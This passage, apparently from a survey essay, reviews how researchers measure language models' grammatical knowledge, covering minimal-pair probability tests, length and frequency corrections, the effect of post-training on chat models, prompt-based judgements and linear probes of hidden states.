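Each correct sentence is a thousand times more probable than its incorrect partner, so the imaginary model gets a perfect score on a test that compares pairs. But the common message with an error, at 10⁻⁹, is a thousand times more probable than the rare message without one, at 10⁻¹². Any threshold low enough to accept the rare correct sentence also accepts the common incorrect one. The model would therefore fail a threshold test, even though it follows the rule equally well for both messages.

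In the paper's example, a well-informed model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", because people write about men far more often than about anyone named Cordelia. If a researcher compares "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself", the rare name lowers the probability of the first and the grammatical error lowers the probability of the second. A model may therefore give the second a higher probability even if it has learned that "he" and "herself" do not match.

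Hu and colleagues combined "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges" into eight strings, of which three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". On average, GPT-2 gave these three higher probabilities than the other five. However, it gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

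A threshold on raw probability also fails for a more general reason. The probabilities of all strings add up to one, so only finitely many strings can have a probability above any given positive value. If grammatical sentences have no maximum length, there are infinitely many of them, and all but a finite number must fall below whatever threshold the researcher picks. Language models give every string some probability, so any ungrammatical string is more probable than infinitely many grammatical sentences.

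Hu and colleagues find it puzzling that models almost always write grammatically even though their probabilities separate good sentences from bad ones poorly. Their own formula seems to explain much of this. A model generating text in effect samples a message and a wording together, and in the table above the correct wording is a thousand times more likely than the error for every message. The text would therefore contain very few of these errors, even though nobody could pick out the bad sentences by their probabilities alone.

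### Three predictions

To check their account of how text comes about, Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from it and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used two base models for each language. The English models were GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion. The Chinese models were a version of GPT-2 trained on Chinese text and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 adapted to Chinese.

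The first prediction is that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, because the sentences share a message. If probability depended only on grammar, every ungrammatical sentence would have about the same tiny probability. The correlation should also be weaker for pairs that differ more in meaning. To measure this difference, the researchers used a separate model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and sorted the pairs into ten groups by the distance between their lists. The correlation was strong in both languages and generally weakened with distance.

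This result fits the theory but is only weak evidence for it. The two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, so almost any probability model, even one based only on word frequencies, would give them similar probabilities.

The second prediction is a harder test because it involves human judgments. Within a pair, the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences should correlate with the difference in log-probability, since both depend mainly on the error. The test used 1,883 English pairs based on examples from *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. People had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. Some pairs were poorly matched, such as one that put a sentence about bruised apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence", so the researchers dropped the quarter of pairs that differed most in spelling.

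Differences in probability correlated with differences in rating in both languages. In English, the correlation also weakened as the paired sentences differed more in meaning, as predicted, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in how much their meanings differed, that Chinese speakers may weigh different things when they judge a sentence, or that the model used to measure meaning was worse in Chinese. Dropping a quarter of the 213 pairs and dividing the rest into ten groups also left only about 16 pairs for each correlation. I would treat the Chinese result as a failure to confirm the theory, not as evidence against it.

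The third prediction concerns the threshold. When researchers pool grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and ignore how they are paired, probability may separate the two groups poorly. Researchers usually measure this separation with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. In the table of common and rare messages, the AUC is 0.75 because the grammatical sentence has the higher probability in three of the four possible comparisons.

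Hu and colleagues computed it for five English datasets, including BLiMP and CoLA, using raw log-probability and four adjusted versions of it. The result never exceeded 0.75 for either model. On ordinary comparisons within pairs, the models were right about 80 per cent of the time.

AUC and accuracy on minimal pairs both measure how often a grammatical sentence scores higher than an ungrammatical one. Pair accuracy compares each grammatical sentence only with its own partner, while AUC compares it with every ungrammatical sentence in the collection. Computing both for the same sentences therefore shows what the pairing contributes. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report both figures for a Dutch and a Chinese collection of minimal pairs in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, using log-probability per token as the score.

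| Model | Dutch, strangers | Dutch, partners | Chinese, strangers | Chinese, partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

In Dutch, matching the sentences raises scores from not far above chance to good, and bigger models improve more. In Chinese, scores are poor either way. If the message were the only obstacle, matching should have helped there too, so probably either these models know less about the Chinese rules or the pairs are not well matched.

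Wang and colleagues also scored single sentences in four languages, using collections that do not pair grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. The AUC was between 0.62 and 0.66 in Swedish, between 0.55 and 0.61 in Italian, and between 0.57 and 0.59 in Japanese. In Russian it was between 0.44 and 0.47, so an ungrammatical sentence was slightly more likely to score higher than a grammatical one. Hu and colleagues note that this can happen if the ungrammatical sentences in a collection have more common messages than the grammatical ones, but nobody has shown whether that is the reason in Russian.

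### Correcting for length and word frequency

Messages differ in ways that have little to do with meaning, such as length and the rarity of their words. People mostly do not count these against a sentence, so a researcher who wants to score single sentences can try to subtract their effects on probability.

The simplest correction is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives the mean log-probability. A more ambitious one is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which also corrects for how common each word is:

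SLOR = (p − u) / ℓ

Here p is the sentence's log-probability under the model, ℓ is its length in tokens, and u is the log-probability it would have if each token were drawn independently according to its overall frequency. SLOR therefore measures how much knowing the preceding tokens improves the model's prediction of each token, averaged over the sentence.

The pair "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" gives another example, again with invented numbers. For the cat sentence, p is −13 and u is −25.5. For the yak sentence, p is −18 and u is −30.5. The yak sentence is five units less probable, but "yak" is also five units rarer than "cat". Both sentences have a SLOR of 12.5 / 4, or about 3.1, which matches the intuition that they are equally acceptable.

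Lau and colleagues found that, for older kinds of model, SLOR predicted human ratings better than the other corrections they tried. The finding has not held up well in later studies. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR did poorly with the models tested there. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), models predicted which of two sentences people would choose, and taking the token counts into account improved accuracy by only 0.95 per cent on average.

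Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, looked into why. SLOR subtracts the whole of a word's rarity, whatever the model. But a good model is not surprised by a rare word in the right place. If a sentence is about herders in Tibet, the model may expect "yak" about as strongly as it expects "cat" in a sentence about pets. SLOR still gives the sentence full credit for containing a rare word, and its score comes out too high. The remedy that Tjuatja and colleagues propose, called MORCELA, lets the data decide how large each correction should be:

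MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR. They estimated β and γ separately for each model by fitting them to human ratings of 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, and checked the fit on held-out sentences. The models came from two families, Pythia and OPT, and had up to 30 billion parameters.

β was below 1 in every model, and it was generally lower in the larger models, which were better at predicting rare words in context. γ was always above 0, which means that dividing by length overcorrects as well. One way to understand γ is as a fixed amount of log-probability that every sentence loses at its start, in addition to a steady amount per token. Dividing the total by length then lowers the scores of short sentences more, because the starting loss is spread over fewer tokens. Adding γ back before dividing removes this bias. Most of the improvement came from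 γ, and adjusting β by itself helped little or not at all.

MORCELA raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.33 over raw log-probability and up to 0.17 over SLOR, with the largest gains in the two biggest Pythia models. The best score Tjuatja and colleagues could expect was 0.860, which is how closely the average ratings from two halves of the human judges matched. They say the gain over SLOR closed 46 per cent of the distance to that score. These figures imply correlations of roughly 0.33 for raw log-probability, 0.49 for SLOR and 0.66 for MORCELA.

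So the choice of correction matters a lot, and a researcher who reports a weak correlation using raw probabilities may mostly be measuring sentence length. But 0.66 is well short of 0.86. MORCELA also needs human ratings before it can score anything, and Tjuatja and colleagues tested it only in English.

The corrections help less with sorting grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Mean log-probability and SLOR consistently did best in the tests by Hu and colleagues, but neither took the AUC above 0.75. Leivada, Dentella and Günther used the sentences from the original dispute and found that dividing by length made their best threshold slightly worse. This is roughly what the theory implies, because length and word frequency are only part of what makes one message more common than another. The corrections don't adjust for the fact that people write about water in a glass more often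 than laptops in a glass.

### Cold laptops, and other ways for the margin to mislead

The laptops come from an experiment by Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They began with 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the end of each in four ways:

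- "cold beer" is a less frequent phrase.
- "water cold" breaks a rule of word order.
- "cold tears" is a strange thing to want.
- "cold laptops" makes no sense, since nobody can drink a laptop.

They reasoned that if probability were a good stand-in for grammaticality, "water cold" should cause the largest drop in probability. In eight models, however, the strange sentences lost about as much probability as the ungrammatical ones, and the senseless ones consistently lost more.

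They compare inferring grammar from probability to judging how salty a dish is by the diner's face. Too much salt makes the diner grimace, but so does too much oregano. If a researcher serves only dishes that differ in salt, the diner's expression will correspond perfectly to the saltiness, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it always does.

The analogy is a good one, and it shows that we can't treat a low probability, or even a large drop in probability, as a sign of bad grammar. But Hu and colleagues do not make that claim, and their formula predicts the laptop result. "Cold water" and "cold laptops" are both grammatical, so the margin between them is the difference between two message probabilities, which can be arbitrarily large. The analogy is also consistent with using minimal pairs. A cook who makes two identical plates, adds salt to one and watches the diner's face can learn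 whether the diner tastes salt, but can't use the face to find out what is wrong with someone else's dish. Similarly, probability can test whether a model is sensitive to a rule that a linguist already knows, but it is a poor tool for discovering which sentences break rules.

That defence depends on the pair being well matched and on the formula's assumptions, some of which are doubtful. Hu and colleagues list six assumptions and say that the cases where they fail might also be informative.

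One assumption is that errors are rare, and about equally rare for all messages. If writers make a mistake often, ε is large and the margin shrinks. People often write sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", for example, because a plural noun comes just before the verb. Hu and colleagues give the example of a message that needs three nested clauses, which writers would be more likely to get wrong. If most writers use the form that the handbooks reject, the assumption fails and the "wrong" sentence gets the higher probability, as happened with the Ukrainian vocative.

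Katzir therefore has a point, because the margin is itself a likelihood. It reflects how rarely people make a certain error when they have a certain thing to say. But that is much closer to grammar than the likelihood of a whole sentence is. To give errors a low probability in thousands of sentences it has never seen, a model must have learned something general about what counts as an error.

The formula also assumes that A is constant, which can fail when an ungrammatical string is one step from two different correct sentences. "The moon emerge" could be "The moon emerges" with a faulty verb or "The moons emerge" with a faulty noun, and Hu and colleagues count both as minimal pairs in their toy example. GPT-2 gets the second pair wrong, giving "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". Most people who write "The moon emerge" will have meant one moon, so most of the string's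 probability comes from a much more common message than that of "The moons emerge", and A is not constant across the pair.

Real tests have the same weakness. Futrell's slides compare "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" with "The key to the cabinets are rusty", and GPT-2 assigns the grammatical one about 3.25 times the probability. But the two sentences have different nouns, so they may not express the same message. Comparing "The key to the cabinets is rusty" with "The key to the cabinets are rusty" instead would change only the verb and keep the writer's likely meaning the same.

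The theory also assumes that the model has learned the probabilities of real text reasonably well. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found that under certain conditions all the models they tested gave impossible sentences higher probabilities than merely unlikely ones. For example, a model could rate a parking ticket "given by the brake" as more probable than one given by an explorer, even though a brake cannot write a ticket. This may be because brakes are more closely associated with cars. The error does little harm within a minimal pair, since the same bad estimate affects both sentences. But it suggests that researchers should not try to correct an unmatched comparison by estimating how plausible each message is and subtracting that from the model's score.

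### What would be a fair comparison with people?

Leivada, Dentella and Günther object to minimal pairs even if the pairs are a sound test of a rule, because people do not need to see a good sentence to know that a bad one is bad. They argue that a model that does need this already differs from people, and that it is a double standard to give people one sentence at a time and models two. Defenders of the method reply that pairs are necessary to control for word frequency and meaning, but Leivada, Dentella and Günther think this only shows that probability never measured grammar. They also think it is a mistake to ask which of two sentences is "more" grammatical, since a sentence either breaks a rule or does not.

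Hu and colleagues answer that a fair test has to suit what it is testing. A language model learns to predict text, which includes learning what people are likely to say, so we should not judge it by a quantity that its training gives it no reason to keep independent of meaning.

I think both sides are right, but about different questions. A matched pair is the best test of whether a base model has learned a rule, because it depends least on other things. But a score on pairs doesn't show that a model judges sentences the way people do. That claim requires evidence of the model judging sentences one at a time.

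The double standard also runs in the other direction, because the threshold test treats a sentence's probability as a judgement of its grammar, and nobody tests people this way. If we asked people how likely they were to come across each sentence, they would surely rate "Cordelia went to the store herself" low, and their answers would probably not separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones very well either. People's actual judgements are also influenced by probability. In *Word and construction probabilities explain the acceptability of certain long-distance dependency structures*, Poliak, Chen and Gibson (2025) found that how common the words and constructions are in questions like "What did Mary whine that John bought?" accounts for how acceptable people find those questions.

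Still, people asked about grammar can largely ignore how likely a message is. The doctoral students who judged CoLA's sentences one by one agreed with its labels 86 per cent of the time, and no threshold on probability comes near that. A sentence's total probability depends on both its message and its grammar, so it cannot show whether a model represents the two separately. Some evidence suggests that models do. Wang and colleagues, and Li and Kim (2026) in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, could sort single sentences by their grammar using simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity.

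Researchers can also make the comparison between people and models fairer by giving people the models' task. BLiMP did this with online workers, who did somewhat better than GPT-2.

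## Are direct probabilities still the better measure for chat-trained models?

The argument for comparing sentence probabilities assumes that a model's probabilities reflect how often people write things. Post-training shifts the probabilities away from those frequencies, so a chat model could do worse on a probability test without having lost any knowledge of grammar.

### What further training can do to a bare sentence

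Post-training mainly shapes what a model writes in reply to a user, whereas a minimal-pair test scores a sentence such as "Every child has studied" with nothing before it. Developers have little reason to care what probability a chat model gives that sentence, so the probability can drift. This can happen even if the model's grasp of the verb rule stays the same, because the sentence's probability also depends on every word after the verb.

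Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Every child" a base model gives "has" 3 units more log-probability than "have", but gives "studied" 1 unit less after "has" than after "have". The margin for the grammatical sentence is +2, so the model passes. Now suppose that post-training leaves the preference for "has" at 3 but makes next-word predictions more erratic, so that "studied" gets 5 units less after "has" than after "have". The margin is now −2 and the model fails the pair, although it prefers the right verb as strongly as before.

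A comparable effect exists outside grammar. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to pick one of two options, with a 70 per cent chance of the first and a 30 per cent chance of the second. It picked the first in all 200 tries. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it gave the right figures. They also measured how far the picks of open models strayed from a set of target distributions, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The distance for OLMo 2 was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.41 and 0.44 after two later stages. Instruction tuning took Qwen2.5 from 0.20 to 0.54, but training it on trillions of extra tokens without instructions left it at 0.17. So post-training can distort a model's probabilities even when the model can still give the correct information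 if asked for it.

That is only an analogy for grammar, though there is some indirect evidence from inside the models. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the parts of each model that handle agreement in different languages, and found that instruction tuning left their similarity largely unchanged in five pairs of models. This does not rule out a change that affected all the languages alike.

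Further training may also make it easier to find out what a model knows about grammar by asking it. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) reports that base models appear unable to judge grammar explicitly, and that the ability emerges after fine-tuning on even small collections of instructions that contain no grammaticality judgements. If so, post-training could lower scores on probability-based tests and raise scores on tests that ask the model for a judgement.

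### How far the direct scores fall

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, rebuilt all 67 sets of BLiMP pairs with words of controlled frequency and tested seven base models and three post-trained ones. In an extreme case, the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B got 77.4 per cent of pairs right when scored by sentence probability, while the post-trained version got 58.9 per cent.

The other two post-trained models differ, with Qwen2.5 72B falling from 76.6 to 75.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B rising from 75.3 to 76.4. White and Arase's own figures for Llama are an exception to their claim that instruction tuning consistently reduces accuracy measured by sentence probability.

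On the rarest words, Gemma's average margin in favour of the grammatical sentence barely changed with post-training, from 2.62 to 2.58. But its accuracy on these pairs fell from 76.0 to 58.3 per cent, so the margins of individual pairs must vary much more in the post-trained model. If the margins followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 3.7 in the base model and 12 in the post-trained one. This is a rough calculation, because the pairs come from 67 different sets, but it fits the idea that post-training left the average preference intact and added a lot of noise.

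Chen and Jumelet measured the loss more widely. Their 121,305 pairs, in 101 languages, all test agreement between a subject and a verb or participle. They compared base and post-trained versions of models from six families and scored each pair in four ways. The first used each sentence on its own. The second put a short English cue before it, such as "The following is a sentence in German", and the third put the cue in the language of the sentence. The fourth asked in English which of two numbered sentences was correct. They gave post-trained models all inputs in the chat format those models expect, whereas White and Arase scored the bare sentences.

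The table gives average accuracy for the largest model in each family, with every language counting equally.

| Method | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | 81.85% | 78.32% |
| Sentence after an English cue | 83.57% | 80.13% |
| Sentence after a cue in its own language | 83.98% | 80.61% |
| Question about two numbered sentences | 70.06% | 69.60% |

The direct score fell by about three and a half points on average. Gemma 4 31B again fell the most, from 85.56 to 76.09 per cent, while the largest Qwen 3.5 model lost only one point. The families had similar scores before post-training, so the size of the loss seems to depend on how each developer trains its models, but the developers have not published enough detail to show which step matters. Across all the sizes tested, the base version scored higher in 19 of 23 comparisons, and the four exceptions were all Qwen models.

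Chen and Jumelet say that low-resource languages, those with little text on the web, lose the most accuracy. Whether this holds depends on how the loss is measured. The first two columns below are their averages for the sentence alone. The last column divides the loss by the base model's margin above 50 per cent, the score it would get by guessing.

| Languages, by amount of web text | Base | Post-trained | Loss in points | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
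|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (7 languages) | 97.85% | 94.51% | 3.3 | 7% |
| High (38) | 93.86% | 89.94% | 3.9 | 9% |
| Middle (20) | 83.21% | 79.00% | 4.2 | 13% |
| Low or none (36) | 65.31% | 62.53% | 2.8 | 18% |

Scores fell by the fewest percentage points in the languages with the least text. But the base models did much worse in these languages, and the drop was the largest relative to the base models' performance. Some of these languages have very small test sets (Tupinambá has nine pairs), so their individual scores are unreliable.

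The individual pairs give better support for the claim. Post-training turned 14.5 per cent of Gemma 4 31B's answers from right to wrong and 2.9 per cent from wrong to right. The losses were concentrated in pairs where the base model had a weak preference, with a median margin of 5.0 for pairs lost and 8.0 for pairs kept. But when Chen and Jumelet compared pairs with equal margins, the odds of losing one were still 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the lowest group of languages than in the highest, in every family.

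Some of the lost pairs are surprisingly easy. The post-trained Gemma gave "Many details remains to be worked out" a higher probability than the version with "remain". Of the 43 English pairs it lost, 37 had no misleading noun between the subject and the verb. The model writes fluent English, so it can still apply this rule, and the test must be measuring something else about the sentence.

### Better ways to use the probabilities

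Besides scoring a bare sentence or reading a model's reply, researchers can score text that places the sentence inside a template. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, compared nine methods on BLiMP and CLiMP, a similar Chinese collection. Three methods scored the bare sentence, with and without corrections for length. Four scored text with the sentence inside a template, and two asked the model a question. They tested four base models and their four post-trained versions, using five wordings of every template and question.

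Two methods did best. One puts a sentence such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before the test sentence and adds up the log-probabilities of the whole text. This beat the plain sentence score for every model in both languages, by 0.4 to 6.4 points. A model may assign less probability to errors in a sentence that the text has just described as acceptable, which would make ε smaller and the margin larger in the formula from the previous section.

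The other asks whether a sentence is acceptable and reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

Score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The researcher computes this score separately for each sentence in a pair and counts the sentence with the higher score as the model's choice. Suppose the good sentence scores 0.97 and the bad one 0.94. Judged by its replies, the model would answer "Yes" to both and get one wrong, but comparing the scores marks the pair as correct. A general bias towards "Yes" raises both scores and mostly cancels out, and there are no numbered options, so a preference for one option number can't affect the result.

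On the English pairs, the "Yes" comparison was the best method for five of the six models. With it, the post-trained Llama 3 70B scored 88.9 per cent, compared with 77.1 using the plain sentence probability. The base version did worse with the "Yes" comparison, scoring 73.6 compared with 79.6. In Chinese, the template method was best for every model, and the "Yes" comparison was worse than the plain sentence probability for five of the six.

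The two methods also had different strengths. In English, the "Yes" comparison did better on subject–verb agreement and on binding, the rules for what words like "themselves" can refer to. The template did better on quantifiers such as "all" and "every", and on ellipsis, where a speaker leaves out words that the listener can fill in. In Chinese, the "Yes" comparison did better on coverbs, which work somewhat like prepositions, and the template did better on the rule that a noun comes last in its phrase.

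Ide and colleagues could not explain why each method did better in some cases. The "Yes" comparison was less sensitive to differences in length, but those differences did not account for the pattern. Both methods were less accurate when the bad sentence had the same words as the good one in a different order, as with the good "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and the bad "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Average accuracy was 71.6 per cent on such sets and 87.9 per cent on the rest.

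Combining the methods by majority vote raised accuracy further, and the base version of Qwen2 reached 90.2 per cent on BLiMP. Ide and colleagues describe this as better than people, but they compare it with the score for individual workers. The workers' majority choice was right more often than any of these methods.

White and Arase tried the same two methods on newer models. The scores below are averages over their three bands of word frequency.

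| Model | Sentence alone | Inside a template | Comparing "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3% | 78.8% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 78.1% | 80.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 77.9% | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 74.9% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
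| Gemma 4 31B, post-trained | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, post-trained | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% |

The post-trained Gemma 4 31B has the lowest score in the first column and the highest in the last, which is strong evidence that it kept its grammatical knowledge. The template recovered only a little of that knowledge. Comparing "Yes" was the best method for all three post-trained models by a clear margin.

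Results for the base models varied more. The smallest, Gemma 4 E4B, was near chance on the "Yes" comparison, and Mistral 7B did worse on it than by sentence probability, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B did better. So some base models can judge grammar when asked, but their judgements are weak. In the base Gemma 4 31B, the score for "Yes" was on average 0.06 to 0.08 higher for good sentences than for bad ones, compared with 0.41 to 0.45 after post-training. A test that recorded only the word "Yes" or "No" would miss most of a difference that small.

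A cue also helped in Chen and Jumelet's 101 languages. Naming the language in that language raised the average for post-trained models from 78.32 to 80.61 per cent. The gain was near zero in languages with a lot of web text and larger in those with little. Chen and Jumelet therefore recommend native-language prompts. But the English cue raised the average to 80.13, so most of the average gain came from having a cue rather than from the language it was in.

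### What rare words add

White and Arase built their sentence pairs to test whether a model's grammar depends on familiar words. They kept BLiMP's templates but drew the nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands. Words in the common band occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of English, and words in the rarest band occur once per 6 million to once per 60 million. They made 1,000 pairs for each of the 67 sets in each band. One rare pair is "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" against "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman".

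Rare words made sentences much less probable but had little effect on the choice within a pair. The base models' accuracy, measured by sentence probability, fell by 0.6 to 2.6 points from the common band to the rarest. The models are also unlikely to have seen many of the word combinations before, since 86 per cent of neighbouring word pairs in the rarest band (a verb and its object, for example) never occur in a large corpus of American English, compared with 9 per cent in the original BLiMP. If the models were only recognising familiar phrases, their accuracy should have fallen much further.

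The loss was concentrated in rules that depend on knowing a particular word. To reject "lolled" in the example, a model has to know that nobody can loll a person. To accept "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself", it has to know that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun, and therefore a woman. On the set containing that sentence, accuracy by the "Yes" comparison fell by 17.9 points. Accuracy on agreement was stable, and sometimes improved. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the familiar phrase "sergeants have" can mislead a model into preferring "have" to "has". Replacing the common words with rare ones makes that mistake less likely.

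The results also depend on the method. In the set that tests which verbs can go without an object, accuracy by sentence probability barely moved, from 66.6 to 65.0 per cent, while accuracy by the "Yes" comparison fell from 87.0 to 72.6. The small drop for sentence probability mostly reflects its poor accuracy even with common words, rather than robustness.

Some of the decline may come from the sentences, so White and Arase gave 720 pairs to three native speakers, who could also decline to choose. The pairs came from 12 sets, including eight on which the models had got worse. On those eight, when the speakers made a choice, they picked the intended sentence 97.7 per cent of the time with common words and 87.7 per cent with the rarest. They declined to choose 15.6 per cent of the time with common words and 32.5 per cent with the rarest. On the sets where the models had been stable, the speakers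 were right about 98 per cent of the time, however rare the words were.

People who do not know a word have the same trouble as the models, but this does not fully explain the models' drop in accuracy on rare words. On the same pairs, the models' accuracy by the "Yes" comparison fell by 6.7 points from common to rarest words, and by 4.2 points when White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two of the three speakers had answered as intended. The sample is small and the sentences in the different frequency bands are not matched, so these figures are more useful for checking the test material than for comparing people with models.

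### Why asking works in one study and fails in the other

The post-trained models that White and Arase tested did much better when asked about grammar than when scored by direct probabilities, whereas Chen and Jumelet's did almost nine points worse on average. The two studies ask in different ways. White and Arase show the model each sentence separately and compare the probability of "Yes" for the two. Chen and Jumelet show it both sentences and have it answer "1" or "2". They use only one order per pair, so position bias remains in the score.

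The question format affected scores when Ide and colleagues tested six models on the same English pairs. For five of the models, comparing the probabilities of "Yes" scored 3.5 to 8.2 points higher than asking for a choice between "A" and "B". Part of the gap arose because some models were biased toward one letter.

Language and the choice of grammatical rules also matter. Chen and Jumelet question the models in English, even about languages such as Gothic and Hittite. They also test only agreement, which leaves little room for asking to do better in the best-resourced languages, where even the post-trained models score 94.51 per cent when measured by direct probabilities. Ide and colleagues' results in Chinese suggest that the advantage of the "Yes" comparison might shrink outside English even if everyone used the same format.

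Size may explain more than any of these. For the post-trained versions of Gemma 4, Chen and Jumelet report the following.

| Post-trained Gemma 4 | Sentence alone | Question with two options |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 72.28% | 63.06% |
| E4B | 74.61% | 63.03% |
| 26B | 74.56% | 77.75% |
| 31B | 76.09% | 82.33% |

The direct score hardly changes with size, but the score from asking the model rises by 19 points and overtakes it. The nine-point average deficit also includes a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and TinyAya with 3.35 billion, which both scored below 60 per cent when asked. Without those two, the deficit among the other four families is under three points. All three of White and Arase's post-trained models in the table had at least 31 billion parameters. A post-trained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, which they also tested, gained only about five points from the "Yes" comparison. Song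 and colleagues likewise found that the largest models were more accurate when asked.

A direct probability test is still a sound default for a base model, preferably with the sentence inside a template. For a large post-trained model in English, it is now the weaker choice, and for Gemma 4 31B it is badly misleading. For small chat models or languages with little text, neither method is dependable enough to use alone.

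### Models that give only answers

Companies sell most of the strongest models as a service, and researchers usually test these by reading their replies. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), the widest recent test, covers 53 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 30 languages. The models saw 100 sentences per language, half of them with an error, and were asked whether there were "any grammar or spelling issues". Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at about 68 per cent correct, and most models were near chance.

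These scores are low by design. Professional linguists wrote the sentences to fool models, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of five test models misjudged it. Burkert and colleagues then kept the hardest ones. The results show that current models have blind spots but are a poor estimate of how often a model misjudges ordinary sentences.

The models erred mostly by accepting bad sentences. In this test, that meant answering "No", because the question was whether the sentence had a problem. The models that Dentella and colleagues tested also accepted too many bad sentences, but by answering "Yes". The tendency to accept sentences may therefore be more general than the tendency to agree with the question.

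People commonly make some of these errors too. One Finnish example uses "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the standard "Thaimaahan". A sentence-probability test might also fail on such items, as it did with the Ukrainian vocative, so the low scores do not show that asking the model was the wrong method. Burkert and colleagues do not treat a wrong answer as proof that the knowledge is missing.

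Chat models can do very well on sentences that nobody selected for difficulty. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 405B to rate sentences from 1 to 5. The 80 sets of sentences, in English and Norwegian, covered three constructions that linguists have long used in arguments about sentence structure. GPT-4's ratings matched the expected ones on all the English questions like "Will the boy who is crying go outside?", where the bad version moves the wrong auxiliary verb to the front. For questions that link two clauses, such as "Which book did John read and Mary review?", its ratings matched 83 per cent of the time in English but 29 per cent in Norwegian, so a good result in English is again weak evidence of how a model will do in another language.

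Researchers often have to rely on a model's replies because not every provider shows token probabilities. Downloadable models, such as those tested by White and Arase and by Chen and Jumelet, give access to the probability of every token. OpenAI's commercial service returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position for GPT-4o, and Jang and colleagues used these. In 2025, Google offered something similar for some Gemini models, but Anthropic did not for Claude.

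Such a list covers the tokens that the model itself writes. Researchers can usually use it to compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in a one-word answer, provided both are among the 20. It does not give the probability of a sentence that they supply, so they cannot run the standard minimal-pair test on these models.

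## Can grammatical knowledge be read from a model's internal activity instead?

Researchers who can download a model can also examine the numbers it computes before it produces probabilities. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, often a few thousand long, called the token's hidden state. If hidden states differ consistently between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the model has information about grammar that a sentence's total probability may obscure.

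### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. To probe for grammaticality, they run thousands of labelled sentences through the model, record a hidden state for each, and fit the classifier to predict the labels. The model itself does not change. A linear probe gives each number in the hidden state a weight, multiplies the two, and adds up the results:

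score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "grammatical". As an invented example, suppose hidden states had only two numbers, the weights were 2 and −1, and b was 0. A sentence with the hidden state (3, 1) would score 5, and one with (1, 4) would score −2. Researchers keep probes this simple so that they can't learn the grammar on their own.

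Even a simple probe can learn more from its training labels than from the model. Belinkov reviews remedies for this problem in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). In one, researchers also train the probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtract its score on them from its score on the real labels. Linear probes tend to pass this check, while more complex probes often do not.

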